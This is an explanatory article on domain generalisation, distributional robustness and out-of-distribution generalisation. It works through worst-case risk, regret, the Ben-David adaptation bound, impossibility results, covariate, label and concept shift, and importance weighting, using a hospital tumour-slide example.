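# Domain generalisation, distributional robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation

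## The problem and its three names

Domain generalisation, distributional robustness and out-of-distribution generalisation are overlapping areas of machine learning research that study the same problem. A model is often less accurate when people use it in circumstances that differ from those its training data came from. Researchers ask how far accuracy can fall and whether a different way of training would prevent the fall. They came to the problem from different directions and never settled on a common vocabulary, so the same phrase can mean different things in two papers from the same year.

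Suppose developers train a model to detect tumours in microscope images of tissue, using slides from two hospitals that pathologists have labelled. A third hospital then buys the model, but it stains its slides differently, uses another make of scanner and treats an older population. *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, traces much of the variation in medical images to such differences between clinical centres. One of the data sets it lists, Camelyon17-WILDS, holds 455,954 samples from five hospitals, so that researchers can train a model on some hospitals and test it on another. Accuracy can fall drastically even between collections of ordinary photographs. The survey recounts an early experiment by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros in which a classifier that recognised people was 99.6% accurate on Caltech101, the collection that supplied its training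 images, but 11.8% accurate on another collection, LabelMe.

The tumour model is a case of supervised learning. From examples, each an input $x$ (an image) with a label $y$ (tumour or no tumour), an algorithm produces a predictor $f$, a function that returns a label for any new input. A loss function $\ell(f(x),y)$ scores each prediction. The simplest one for classification, 0–1 loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of a predictor under a distribution $P$ of inputs and labels is its expected loss:

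$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

With 0–1 loss the risk is simply the error rate. Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can compute the risk directly. What the developers do have is $n$ labelled examples, and the average loss on those:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the predictor that minimises this average. If the examples come from several places, ERM pools them and ignores where each came from.

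The case for ERM rests on the assumption that all examples, in training and in use, are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same distribution. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under this assumption, the average loss converges to the true risk as the sample grows, so a predictor that minimises the average loss comes close to minimising the true risk. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) adds Vladimir Vapnik's classical result that no algorithm does better than ERM in the limit of unlimited data if nothing else is known about the distribution. The i.i.d. assumption fails at the third hospital. The average loss on the training slides still converges to the risk at the first two hospitals, but neither formula contains a term for the third.

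Researchers call each such setting a domain, or an environment. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) defines a domain as a joint distribution of inputs and labels, and most later authors use the same definition. A hospital's patients form one domain. In other data sets that Zhou and colleagues list, the domains are 1,888 speakers, 323 wildlife cameras, or four Amazon product categories. Source domains supply the training data, and a target domain is one where people use or test the model.

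### Three names

Domain generalisation began in 2011 with *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, in which Blanchard, Lee and Scott considered the task of sorting cells in blood samples. A flow cytometer measures several physical and chemical properties of every cell in a sample. Before a pathologist can diagnose a disease such as leukaemia, someone has to pick out the cells of the relevant type. Experts do this by hand ("gating"), drawing boundaries on a series of scatter plots, and a modern laboratory sees dozens of cases a day. The archives hold data from many patients whose cells experts have already sorted, but every new patient has a somewhat different distribution of cells, for both biological and technical reasons. For example, lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, have low side-scatter and high CD45 values in every patient, but the exact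 boundary that separates them from other cells varies.

Blanchard and his co-authors turned this into a general problem, in which a learner has $N$ labelled training samples from $N$ similar but distinct distributions and must label a test sample from yet another. They assumed that all of these distributions are themselves random draws from a distribution over distributions (a meta-distribution), so the old patients are informative about the new one. Their predictor takes both the cell and the whole unlabelled sample to which it belongs, so a patient whose readings all run high can get a different boundary from one whose readings run low. They tried it on 35 healthy people, ten for training and 25 for testing. It misclassified 2.29% of the test cells, compared with 2.32% for a single classifier fitted to the pooled cells of the ten people in the training set. The experiment showed that the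 method ran and did no harm, but a difference of 0.03 percentage points is too small to show that it improved accuracy.

Muandet and colleagues introduced the name two years later, while working on the same blood-cell problem. They stressed that the test data come from domains unavailable during training and that the classifier should work on new patients "without retraining". Their method searches for a transformation of the inputs that makes the source domains similar while preserving the relationship between input and label. Computer vision researchers then adopted the problem, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same objects as domains, and most of the later literature concerns images.

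Distributional robustness has an older and more mathematical pedigree. Arjovsky credits the idea to Abraham Wald's work of 1945, and the modern version comes out of robust optimisation, the branch of applied mathematics in which one plans for the least favourable values of whatever one does not know. Here the unknown is the test distribution. One writes down a set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions that might turn up and judges a predictor by its worst-case risk:

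$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} R_P(f)$$

In distributional robustness, the set of distributions $\mathcal{P}$ need not come from several domains. Often there is a single training distribution, and $\mathcal{P}$ contains every distribution within some distance of it. Choosing the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk over such a set is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Arjovsky warns against confusing the goal of low worst-case risk at test time with the method of minimising the highest risk among the training domains, which is sometimes a poor way to pursue that goal.

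"Robustness" is also used more loosely. Zhou and colleagues use "OOD robustness" for research on how well image classifiers perform on corrupted images. The test sets, such as ImageNet-C, consist of familiar images with artificial corruptions added. A classifier's score on one of these sets is its ordinary accuracy on that altered collection, and calculating it doesn't require a set of possible distributions or a maximum over them. A reader who sees a model described as "robust to distribution shift" therefore has to find out whether the claim is based on a bounded worst case or a measured accuracy.

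Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the broadest of the three terms. It is widely used largely because of work on invariance, the search for features whose relation to the label stays the same across domains. Arjovsky's thesis, which develops one such method (invariant risk minimisation), calls generalisation in-distribution when the processes that produce the training and test examples are indistinguishable, and out-of-distribution otherwise. His example is a system that learns to translate from United Nations documents. New UN documents are an in-distribution test, but requests from ordinary users are out-of-distribution if they differ statistically in any way, even in sentence length or the frequency of certain words. By that standard hardly any real use of a model is in-distribution, and the definition doesn't specify how large a difference has to be before it matters.

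The surveys disagree about how the names relate. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) treats two of them as synonyms: "Domain generalization (DG), i.e., out-of-distribution generalization". A page later, however, it distinguishes itself from *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Shen, 2021), which it describes as a work on OOD generalisation focused on causality and stable networks. This suggests that the two labels did refer to different bodies of work. Zhou and colleagues, also writing in 2021, present domain generalisation as a means to OOD generalisation: it "aims to achieve OOD generalization by using only source data". *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes OOD generalisation the umbrella term, with domain generalisation, DRO and invariant learning as separate branches. *ODP-Bench* (2025)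 uses the same classification, with some criticism: it describes invariant learning as mostly confined to tabular data, says DRO "suffers from over-pessimism", and treats domain generalisation as the branch for images.

That last restriction does not fit the early work on blood cells, whose data were tables of measurements. The founding papers also assumed several source domains and aimed to learn from the differences between them. Wang and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues, also allow a single source, where there are no such differences and the problem becomes close to robustness to corruptions. Definitions differ too on what may be known about the target. Wang and colleagues rule out any access to it in training. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), returning to the problem ten years on, require only that there be no labelled data from it, which fits a predictor that takes the whole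 unlabelled test sample as input before classifying any part of it.

The umbrella reading is the most workable of these, and it allows one piece of work to fall under all three terms. OOD generalisation is the problem of a test distribution that differs from the training distribution. Domain generalisation is the version in which the training data come from labelled source domains and the target is not seen until training is over. Distributional robustness is a standard of success, namely low risk on every distribution in a stated set.

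### Neighbouring problems

Domain adaptation differs from domain generalisation in the data developers have when they train. In the usual form of adaptation, they have labelled slides from the first two hospitals and unlabelled slides from the third, and they fit the model to the third. The unlabelled slides help because they show how the inputs have changed. Muandet and colleagues objected that the process has to be repeated for every new patient, and time is short in diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues add that the target data may not exist before the model goes into use, as with patients who have yet to fall ill or weather that a driving system has yet to encounter.

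The original blood-cell method is close to adaptation because it uses unlabelled data from the new patient, but it uses them only when making predictions and without refitting. Blanchard and his co-authors also contrasted their setting with earlier work without test labels, which had mostly used a single training data set and had mostly assumed that only the inputs change while their relation to the labels stays fixed. In their setting, both the inputs and that relation can vary from patient to patient.

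Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection has a similar name to OOD generalisation but requires nearly the opposite behaviour. If someone feeds the tumour model a holiday snapshot, no label would be right, and the model should flag the input and pass it to a human. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term "OOD detection" to 2017 and uses the classes to distinguish the two tasks. If the test inputs belong to classes that were absent from the training data, then "the model should not make any prediction", and the task is detection. If the classes are the same and only the inputs' appearance has changed, researchers ordinarily want the correct label, and the task is generalisation. A slide from the third hospital belongs to the second group, because it looks unusual but the hospital still needs it labelled.

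The shared adjective still causes confusion. Tamang and colleagues use "OOD data" both for inputs a model should generalise to and for inputs it should reject, and argue that a good model should handle both. They also classify the arrival of new classes as "concept shift", a term many other authors reserve for a change in the relation between inputs and existing labels.

Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often too slightly for people to see, so that the model gets them wrong. Formally, they belong to the OOD problem. An attack turns the training distribution into a new test distribution, and as Arjovsky points out, the attacks considered possible determine which test distributions matter. Yang and colleagues likewise list adversarial examples beside changes of image style. In practice, adversarial attacks differ from shifts such as a hospital's change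 of scanner. An attacker works on one input at a time, keeps each change within a small bound, and can tailor it to the model. A new scanner alters every image, perhaps a great deal, and does so in the same way whichever model the hospital uses. Adversarial examples have therefore become a separate subject, most closely tied to DRO, where small changes to individual inputs are one way of defining how far a distribution may move.

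### A two-cue example

To make the problem exact, we can reduce each image to two cues, its shape and its colour, each of which points to one of two labels. The labels are equally common in every domain. Shape matches the label with probability 0.75 everywhere. Colour matches it with probability 0.9 in the first source domain, 0.8 in the second and 0.1 in the target. The two source domains are the same size, and within each domain the cues are independent given the label. In the hospital story, shape could be the form of the cells, which is an imperfect sign of a tumour at any hospital. Colour could be a tint from the stain, because the first two hospitals happen to process their suspicious slides in a separate batch with a different stain, while the third has the opposite habit.

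Two predictors are worth comparing. "Follow shape" returns whatever label the shape points to, and "follow colour" does the same with the colour. Their accuracies can be read straight off the set-up:

| Predictor | Source 1 | Source 2 | Pooled sources | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Follow shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

On the pooled training data, the rule "follow colour" has a risk of 0.15 and "follow shape" has a risk of 0.25, so ERM selects "follow colour". On the target, that rule has a risk of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for tossing a coin.

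ERM still learns to follow colour when it can use both cues. In the pooled data, colour is right and shape is wrong with probability 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125, while shape is right and colour is wrong with probability 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125. Colour is therefore right on about 65% of the images where the cues disagree, so the best rule for the pooled data is to follow colour every time.

More data would not help in the two-cue example, because shape is right only 75% of the time and colour predicts the label better on the source data however many images the developers collect. Arjovsky discusses a similar case that unlimited data would fix. A classifier has to tell cows from camels, and the cows stand on green pasture in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. A classifier that has learned to look for grass will fail on a cow at the beach. But he notes that the animal's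 shape identifies it perfectly, so with unlimited data ERM would learn to use shape, which is more accurate than grass. The failure there comes from having too few pictures for the size of the model.

Ordinary testing would not expose the fault either, because "follow colour" scores 85% on fresh images from the source hospitals. A more careful developer might train at one hospital and test at the other, but "follow colour" would still score 80% or 90%, depending on the test hospital, and beat "follow shape" in both cases. Unlabelled target images, which domain adaptation uses, would show that something had changed but not which cue, since the two cues agree on 67.5% of the pooled source images and only 30% of the target images.

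The source data alone also don't show that follow shape is the right rule. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time at the third hospital, follow colour would have been the better predictor there, and the slides from the first two hospitals would have looked the same. On the actual target, the best rule is to predict the opposite of what colour indicates, which is right 90% of the time, but nobody would pick that rule from the training data. To prefer shape, a developer has to believe that, across the targets that can occur, the match between colour and label might move well beyond the 0.9 and 0.8 already seen, while the match between shape and label will stay the same. Arjovsky calls OOD generalisation "unsolvable without assumptions on the task at hand", and Yu and colleagues likewise insist that anyone who attempts it must restrict the kinds and degrees of shift in advance.

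## The set of allowed test distributions

A short argument shows that some restriction is unavoidable. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a region $A$ of the input space that never occurs in training makes up a share $Q(A)$ of the inputs at test time. Imagine two targets with the same inputs, whose labels are the same outside $A$ and opposite inside it. The training data are identical in both cases, so an algorithm that learns from them returns the same predictor $f$ whichever target is the real one. At each input in $A$, $f$ is right on one target and wrong on the other, and its two error rates therefore satisfy

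$$R_1(f)+R_2(f)\ge Q(A)$$

At least one of the two risks is $Q(A)/2$ or more. If the whole target lies in $A$, this lower bound is 0.50, the same as the risk of guessing by coin toss. Unlabelled images from the target would not help, because the two targets have the same inputs. Zhao (2026) gives a version of this proof in *From Approximation to Emergence* and interprets it as showing that no algorithm can be robust to every shift.

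In the two-cue example, all four combinations of shape and colour occur in training, so $A$ is empty. But if the relation between inputs and labels may also change, any input can have either label at test time. Reversing every label at the third hospital would give "follow shape" a risk of 0.75 there. With no restriction, every deterministic predictor has a worst-case risk of 1, since some allowed test distribution gives each input the label that the predictor doesn't return. The best possible guarantee is then a risk of 0.50, which comes from tossing a fair coin.

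This is why Arjovsky says the problem is unsolvable without assumptions. He adds that a useful assumption should be weak enough that real problems satisfy it at least approximately, but strong enough that some algorithm can generalise better even when it holds only approximately.

### The three parts of a promise

A guarantee about unseen test data has to specify an allowed set of test distributions $\mathcal{P}$, the data $D$ that the learner observes, and a criterion $C$ that turns a predictor's risks across the set into one number. The promise is that the predictor $\hat f_D$ learned from those data satisfies

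$$C(\hat f_D;\,\mathcal{P})\le b$$

for some stated $b$. If any of the three is missing, a claim that a model "generalises out of distribution" has no definite content.

In the two-cue example, one allowed set contains every domain in which shape matches the label 75% of the time, colour matches it with some probability $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9, and the two cues are independent given the label. The data might be labelled slides from the first two hospitals, with or without unlabelled slides from the third. How useful the unlabelled slides are depends on the allowed set. In this set, the cues agree on a fraction $0.25+0.5p$ of a hospital's images. If developers find that the cues agree on 30% of the third hospital's slides, they can solve for $p=0.1$, conclude that colour is reversed there, and predict the opposite of what it indicates, with a risk of 0.10. If the rate at which shape matches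 the label might also have changed, the 30% agreement would no longer determine $p$.

The usual criterion is the worst-case risk, but there are others. Given a prior distribution over test domains, one could minimise the average risk. Arjovsky accepts that this would make sense, but doubts that people can often express what they know about future domains as a probability distribution, and notes that the integrals would often be intractable even if they could. Other authors use a quantile, such as the level that a predictor's risk stays below on 90% of domains. Another option is regret, which compares the predictor's risk on each domain with that of the best predictor available for that domain.

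### Risk and regret

The worst case has an awkward property when some domains are noisier than others. The noisiest domain can determine the maximum by itself, even though no predictor does well there, and differences between predictors on easier domains then stop counting. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose to subtract the unavoidable part. For a class $\mathcal{F}$ of available predictors, they define

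$$\mathrm{Regret}_P(f)=R_P(f)-\min_{f'\in\mathcal{F}}R_P(f')$$

and choose the predictor whose highest regret over $\mathcal{P}$ is lowest.

Their illustration has two domains and no inputs. The task is to predict a number under squared loss. The number is always 0.1 in one domain, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the other. Only two predictions are available, 0.3 and 0.6.

| Prediction | Risk, constant domain | Risk, coin-flip domain | Worst-case risk | Worst-case regret |
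|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

In the coin-flip domain, 0.25 of the risk is the variance of the coin, which no prediction can remove. Minimising worst-case risk means choosing 0.6. Compared with 0.3, which minimises worst-case regret, this lowers the risk by 0.03 in the coin-flip domain and raises it by 0.21 in the other. Choosing 0.3 is the more sensible compromise between the true means of 0.1 and 0.5.

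Minimising worst-case risk and minimising worst-case regret can also lead to different choices in the two-cue example. Suppose colour matches the label between 65% and 90% of the time in every allowed domain. "Follow colour" then has a worst-case risk of 0.35, compared with 0.25 for "follow shape", so a developer who minimises worst-case risk follows shape. Regret is how much a rule's risk exceeds that of the better rule in the same domain. It is at most 0.10 for "follow colour", where colour matches 65% of the time, and at most 0.15 for "follow shape", where colour matches 90% of the time, so a developer who minimises worst-case regret follows colour.

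Agarwal and Zhang also give a case where minimising worst-case regret leads to a worse choice than minimising worst-case risk. Predictor A has a risk of 0 in one domain and 1 in another, B has 0.5 and 0.9, and C has just over 0.5 and 0.4. Nobody would use A, but it sets the benchmark in the first domain. As a result, B has the lowest worst-case regret. Minimising worst-case risk selects C, whose risk is almost the same as B's in the first domain and 0.5 lower in the second. Regret can therefore be misleading when the predictor that sets the benchmark in one domain performs badly in another.

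The choice between risk and regret depends on how the number will be used. A hospital that needs to know whether a model is safe enough to use should look at the risk, because a missed tumour does the same harm whether or not another model would have found it. Regret is better suited to choosing among models when some domains are hard for all of them, but it also requires knowing the lowest achievable risk on each allowed distribution. Agarwal and Zhang can estimate that risk because they assume that every test distribution is a reweighting of the training distribution, so reweighted labelled training examples can stand in for the test data. Arjovsky describes a looser version of regret that subtracts a chosen baseline from each training domain's risk before taking the maximum. One earlier method uses the variance of the labels in that domain as the baseline.

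### The Ben-David bound

The best-known guarantee of this kind comes from the theory of domain adaptation. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider two labels and a fixed class $\mathcal{H}$ of predictors. They write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the error rates of a predictor $h$ on the source and the target, and prove that every $h$ in the class satisfies

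$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+\lambda$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is what ordinary training tries to make small. The $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence measures how much the inputs have changed, as far as that matters to predictors in the class. For any two predictors $h$ and $h'$, one compares how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest gap:

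$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}=2\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\Big|\Pr_S[h(X)\ne h'(X)]-\Pr_T[h(X)\ne h'(X)]\Big|$$

The joint error $\lambda$ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single predictor in $\mathcal{H}$ achieves, $\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}[\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_T(h)]$, so it is small only if one predictor does well on both domains.

Ben-David and colleagues chose the $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence because one can estimate it from unlabelled samples of both domains, provided the predictor class is not too complex. The more familiar total variation distance compares the probabilities of every possible set of inputs, and nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample of an arbitrary distribution. It also counts changes that could not affect any predictor in the class. In practice, one trains a classifier to tell source inputs from target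 inputs and takes its success as a sign of how far apart the domains are.

The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the predictor that achieves the joint error, and let $\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$ be the frequency with which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on the target. Wherever $h$ is wrong, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. Hence

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\varepsilon_T(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h,h^*)$$

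The frequency of disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$ is at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ higher on the target than on the source, by the definition of the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so $\varepsilon_S(h,h^*)\le\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. Substituting both facts gives the bound, with $\lambda=\varepsilon_S(h^*)+\varepsilon_T(h^*)$.

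For the two-cue example, let the class contain only "follow colour" and "follow shape", and pool the two source hospitals. The rules disagree on 32.5% of source images and 70% of target images, so half the divergence is 0.375. "Follow colour" has errors of 0.15 and 0.90, which sum to 1.05, and "follow shape" has 0.25 twice, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. The bound for "follow colour" is

$$0.15+0.375+0.5=1.025$$

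This is true but uninformative, since no error rate exceeds 1. The bound for "follow shape" is 1.125, although its target error is only 0.25. (Enlarging the class to all sixteen rules that can be built from the two cues would change neither the divergence nor $\lambda$.) The divergence and $\lambda$ are the same for every predictor in the class, so the predictor with the lowest bound is always the one with the lowest source error. Using the bound to choose between the two rules is therefore equivalent to ERM.

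The bound is more informative for a target with a small divergence and a small $\lambda$. If half the divergence were 0.02 and $\lambda$ were 0.05, a source error of 0.03 would guarantee a target error of at most 0.10. Treated as a guarantee, the bound has an allowed set of all targets whose divergence from the source and joint error $\lambda$ are below stated limits, and its criterion is the worst case over that set. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is relative to the best joint predictor, and say that an absolute bound would require stronger assumptions about how the data arise.

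### What unlabelled data leave open

Developers can measure the source error and estimate the divergence, but $\lambda$ includes the target error of $h^*$, which they can't measure without target labels. Suppose again that someone reverses every label at the third hospital, so that colour now matches the label 90% of the time and shape 25% of the time. The images are unchanged and the cues still agree on 30% of them, so no number of unlabelled slides could distinguish this hospital from the original. But "follow colour" now has a source error of 0.15 and a target error of 0.10, down from 0.90, and $\lambda$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

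Zhao warns that choosing features on which source and target look alike can reduce the divergence while increasing $\lambda$. In the two-cue example, the divergence gives no reason to prefer shape over colour, even though shape has the lower $\lambda$. Suppose the developers keep only one cue, and the class contains the rule that follows it and the opposite rule. Taken alone, each cue points to each label half the time at every hospital, so the divergence is zero for either cue. But $\lambda$ is 0.5 if they keep shape and 0.95 if they keep colour.

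A high $\lambda$ can also come from noise in the labels or from a real change in how labels depend on inputs. In the original example, $\lambda$ is 0.5 because shape is wrong a quarter of the time in each domain and the sum counts that noise twice. The relation between shape and label has not changed. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, isolate the part due to a real change. Their models output probabilities, and they measure error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the predicted ones, which is zero for a perfect model however noisy the labels are. They prove that training error plus test error is at least a fixed multiple of the concept shift, which is how much the distribution of labels given inputs differs between training and test. If a flexible model fits the training data perfectly,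 its test error alone must therefore be at least that large. Like $\lambda$, the concept shift cannot be computed from training data alone.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that an algorithm with no labels from the target needs both terms to be small. The paper considers a small divergence, a small $\lambda$, and covariate shift, the common assumption that the distribution of labels given inputs stays fixed while the distribution of inputs changes. A small divergence and a small $\lambda$ are together enough for adaptation, by the 2009 bound, but covariate shift with only one of them is not.

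Their example for covariate shift with a small divergence uses points on the line from 0 to 1. Source and target points alternate at a small spacing, such as 0.01. All source points have label 0 and all target points have label 1. Covariate shift holds because a single labelling rule covers both domains. The predictors are thresholds, which return 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it, so any two of them disagree on an interval. Every interval contains almost the same share of the source as of the target, so the divergence is tiny. For each domain taken alone, some threshold fits perfectly, but the one that fits the source is wrong on at least 99% of the target, and $\lambda$ is 0.99. The two domains have no points in common, which may seem artificial, but they point out that giving each missing point a very small probability would remove this objection without changing the outcome.

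Adaptation can fail under covariate shift even when $\lambda$ is small, for the reason given at the start of this section. Suppose the class contains two predictors that are both perfect on the source but give opposite labels on a target far away from it. If either one is correct on the target, it has no error on either domain, so $\lambda$ is zero, but the learner cannot tell from the source labels which one it is.

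Assuming covariate shift contributes surprisingly little, because it constrains labels only at inputs that occur in both domains. Two microscope images are practically never identical, so any labels on the third hospital's slides would be consistent with the assumption, unless one adds that similar images have similar labels. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner find that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also find that in certain settings most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are often much cheaper.

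Ben-David and colleagues also examine the common practice of reweighting source examples to resemble the target's inputs. They construct pairs of tasks that give the learner the same data, but reweighting greatly improves the predictor in one task and makes it much worse in the other.

These results concern the worst case over all problems that satisfy the stated assumptions, and adaptation often works in practice, as the authors say. Any success must therefore have depended on some further fact about the problem, such as smoothness of the labels. Even a few target labels change the situation. The 2009 paper analyses learners that minimise a weighted sum of target and source error, with weight $\alpha$ on the target. The weighted error differs from the target error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+\lambda)$, so increasing $\alpha$ reduces the part of the bound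 that depends on $\lambda$. However, it also increases random error if the labelled target sample is small.

Another approach is to weaken the guarantee. Zhao describes recent work on "testable learning", in which the learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and either returns a predictor with low risk or rejects the target sample. The user may get no predictor, but does not have to rely on an unchecked assumption that the source and target inputs are similar.

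### A larger set, a weaker promise

If one allowed set contains another, the worst-case risk of every predictor over the larger set is at least as high as over the smaller one, because a maximum cannot fall when there are more distributions to take it over. The lowest worst-case risk that any predictor achieves cannot fall either. For the two-cue example, with the cues independent given the label wherever the set is restricted, the cost looks like this:

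| Allowed test domains | Best rule | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Colour matches 80–90%, shape 75% | Follow colour | 0.20 |
| Colour matches 10–90%, shape 75% | Follow shape | 0.25 |
| Colour matches 10–90%, shape 60–75% | Follow shape | 0.40 |
| No restriction | Toss a coin | 0.50 |

The guarantee of 0.20 is the strongest in the table and is mathematically correct, but it doesn't apply to the third hospital, which lies outside the set. Widening the range for colour brings that hospital into the set and raises the guaranteed risk by only 0.05. However, the rule chosen for the wider set, "follow shape", makes errors on 25% of slides at a hospital where colour matches 85% of the time, when 15% was possible.

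A larger set can also require more data. In Agarwal and Zhang's setting, let $B$ be the largest factor by which any allowed test distribution raises the probability of an example above its probability in training. For $n$ training examples and a bounded, reasonably smooth loss, the worst-case regret of their learned predictor exceeds the best achievable by a term of order $B/\sqrt{n}$. If $B$ doubles, the same guarantee therefore requires about four times as many examples.

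The training data alone cannot determine how large the set should be. When researchers define it as all distributions within some distance of the training distribution, they need prior knowledge of the test distribution to choose that distance, as Zhai (2025) notes in *Contextures*. Zhao suggests that applied researchers might base the set on known differences between hospitals, regions, periods or groups of users. *Impossibility Theorems* asks that an assumption be precise enough to state mathematically, strong enough to yield a guarantee, and "user friendly", meaning that an expert in the subject could judge whether, and how far, it holds for the task at hand. For example, a pathologist could judge whether hospitals stain slides differently much more easily than whether $\lambda$ is below 0.1. In 2010, the paper reported an impression that very few of the assumptions then in use met all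 three requirements.

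## Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The most widely used assumptions about test data keep one part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels fixed and let another part change. One can factor the joint distribution of an input $X$ and a label $Y$ in two ways:

$$P(X,Y)=P(X)\,P(Y\mid X)=P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

In the first product, one draws an image and then a label for it. In the second, one draws a label and then an image to go with it. With $P$ for the source distribution and $Q$ for the target, three kinds of shift have standard names:

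| Shift | Stays fixed | Changes | Everyday case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(Y\mid X)$ | $P(X)$ | A new hospital treats older patients, but the same symptoms indicate the same disease |
| Label shift | $P(X\mid Y)$ | $P(Y)$ | Pneumonia becomes more common, but it looks the same on an X-ray |
| Concept shift | Neither, in general | $P(Y\mid X)$ | Households install solar panels, and a hot afternoon no longer means the same demand on the grid |

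The hospital case resembles one in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The pneumonia case comes from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018). The electricity case adapts an example from Tamang and colleagues, in which a model forecasts demand from past usage times, temperature and humidity.

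These categories overlap. During a pneumonia outbreak, a cough becomes stronger evidence of the disease, so $P(Y\mid X)$ rises even though patients with pneumonia cough no more than before. Label shift therefore usually involves concept shift as well, but of a restricted kind, because anyone who knows the new label proportions can compute the new $P(Y\mid X)$ with Bayes' rule.

Covariate shift is often the more plausible assumption when the inputs cause the label, and label shift when the label causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Lipton and colleagues credit this observation to Bernhard Schölkopf and others.

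### Weighting the training examples

Under covariate shift, developers can estimate a predictor's risk at a new hospital without any labels from it. The method is importance weighting, which Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed in 2000. In the formula for the target risk, one replaces $Q(y\mid x)$ with $P(y\mid x)$, as the assumption allows, and then multiplies and divides by $P(x)$:

$$R_Q(f)=\sum_{x,y}Q(x)P(y\mid x)\,\ell(f(x),y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x)P(y\mid x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

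The last sum is the expected value, over source data, of the loss multiplied by a weight $w(x)=Q(x)/P(x)$. (For continuous inputs, $w$ is a ratio of densities.) The developers therefore minimise a weighted average over the source examples they already have:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w(x_i)\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

If patients over 80 supply 10% of the source slides and 50% of the target slides, and nothing else about the inputs differs, each of their source slides gets a weight of 5 and every other source slide gets a weight of 0.56.

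The derivation requires overlapping support as well as covariate shift, so every input that can occur in the target must also be able to occur in the source. If the source hospitals had no patients over 80, the ratio would have a zero denominator for slides from such patients, and no source slide could replace the missing ones. The developers also need unlabelled inputs from the target to estimate $w$. They commonly do this by training a classifier to distinguish source inputs from target inputs, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input a probability $\pi$ of coming from the target, the estimated weight is $\pi/(1-\pi)$.

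Large weights make the estimate unstable. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, a 2026 paper on learning the weights with a neural network, relates the variance of the weighted loss to the average squared weight, and through it to the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of unweighted examples that would give an equally stable average:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w(x_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}\approx\frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_P[w(X)^2]}$$

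If 10% of the source slides come from patients over 80, 1,000 slides have an effective sample size of about 360. If 1% do, the effective sample size is about 40, because ten slides have to represent half of the target.

*Stratified Learning* (2021) warns that the problem grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose the inputs are $d$ independent measurements, each normally distributed with variance 1, and the mean of each moves by one standard deviation. The average squared weight is then $e^d$. For one measurement this is 2.7, but for ten it is about 22,000, so a million source examples are worth about 45 target examples. A change in variance can be worse. If a single normally distributed measurement has at least twice the variance in the target as in the source, the average squared weight is infinite. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017)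 notes that the usual guarantees for importance weighting require this average to be finite, and that in practice it often isn't.

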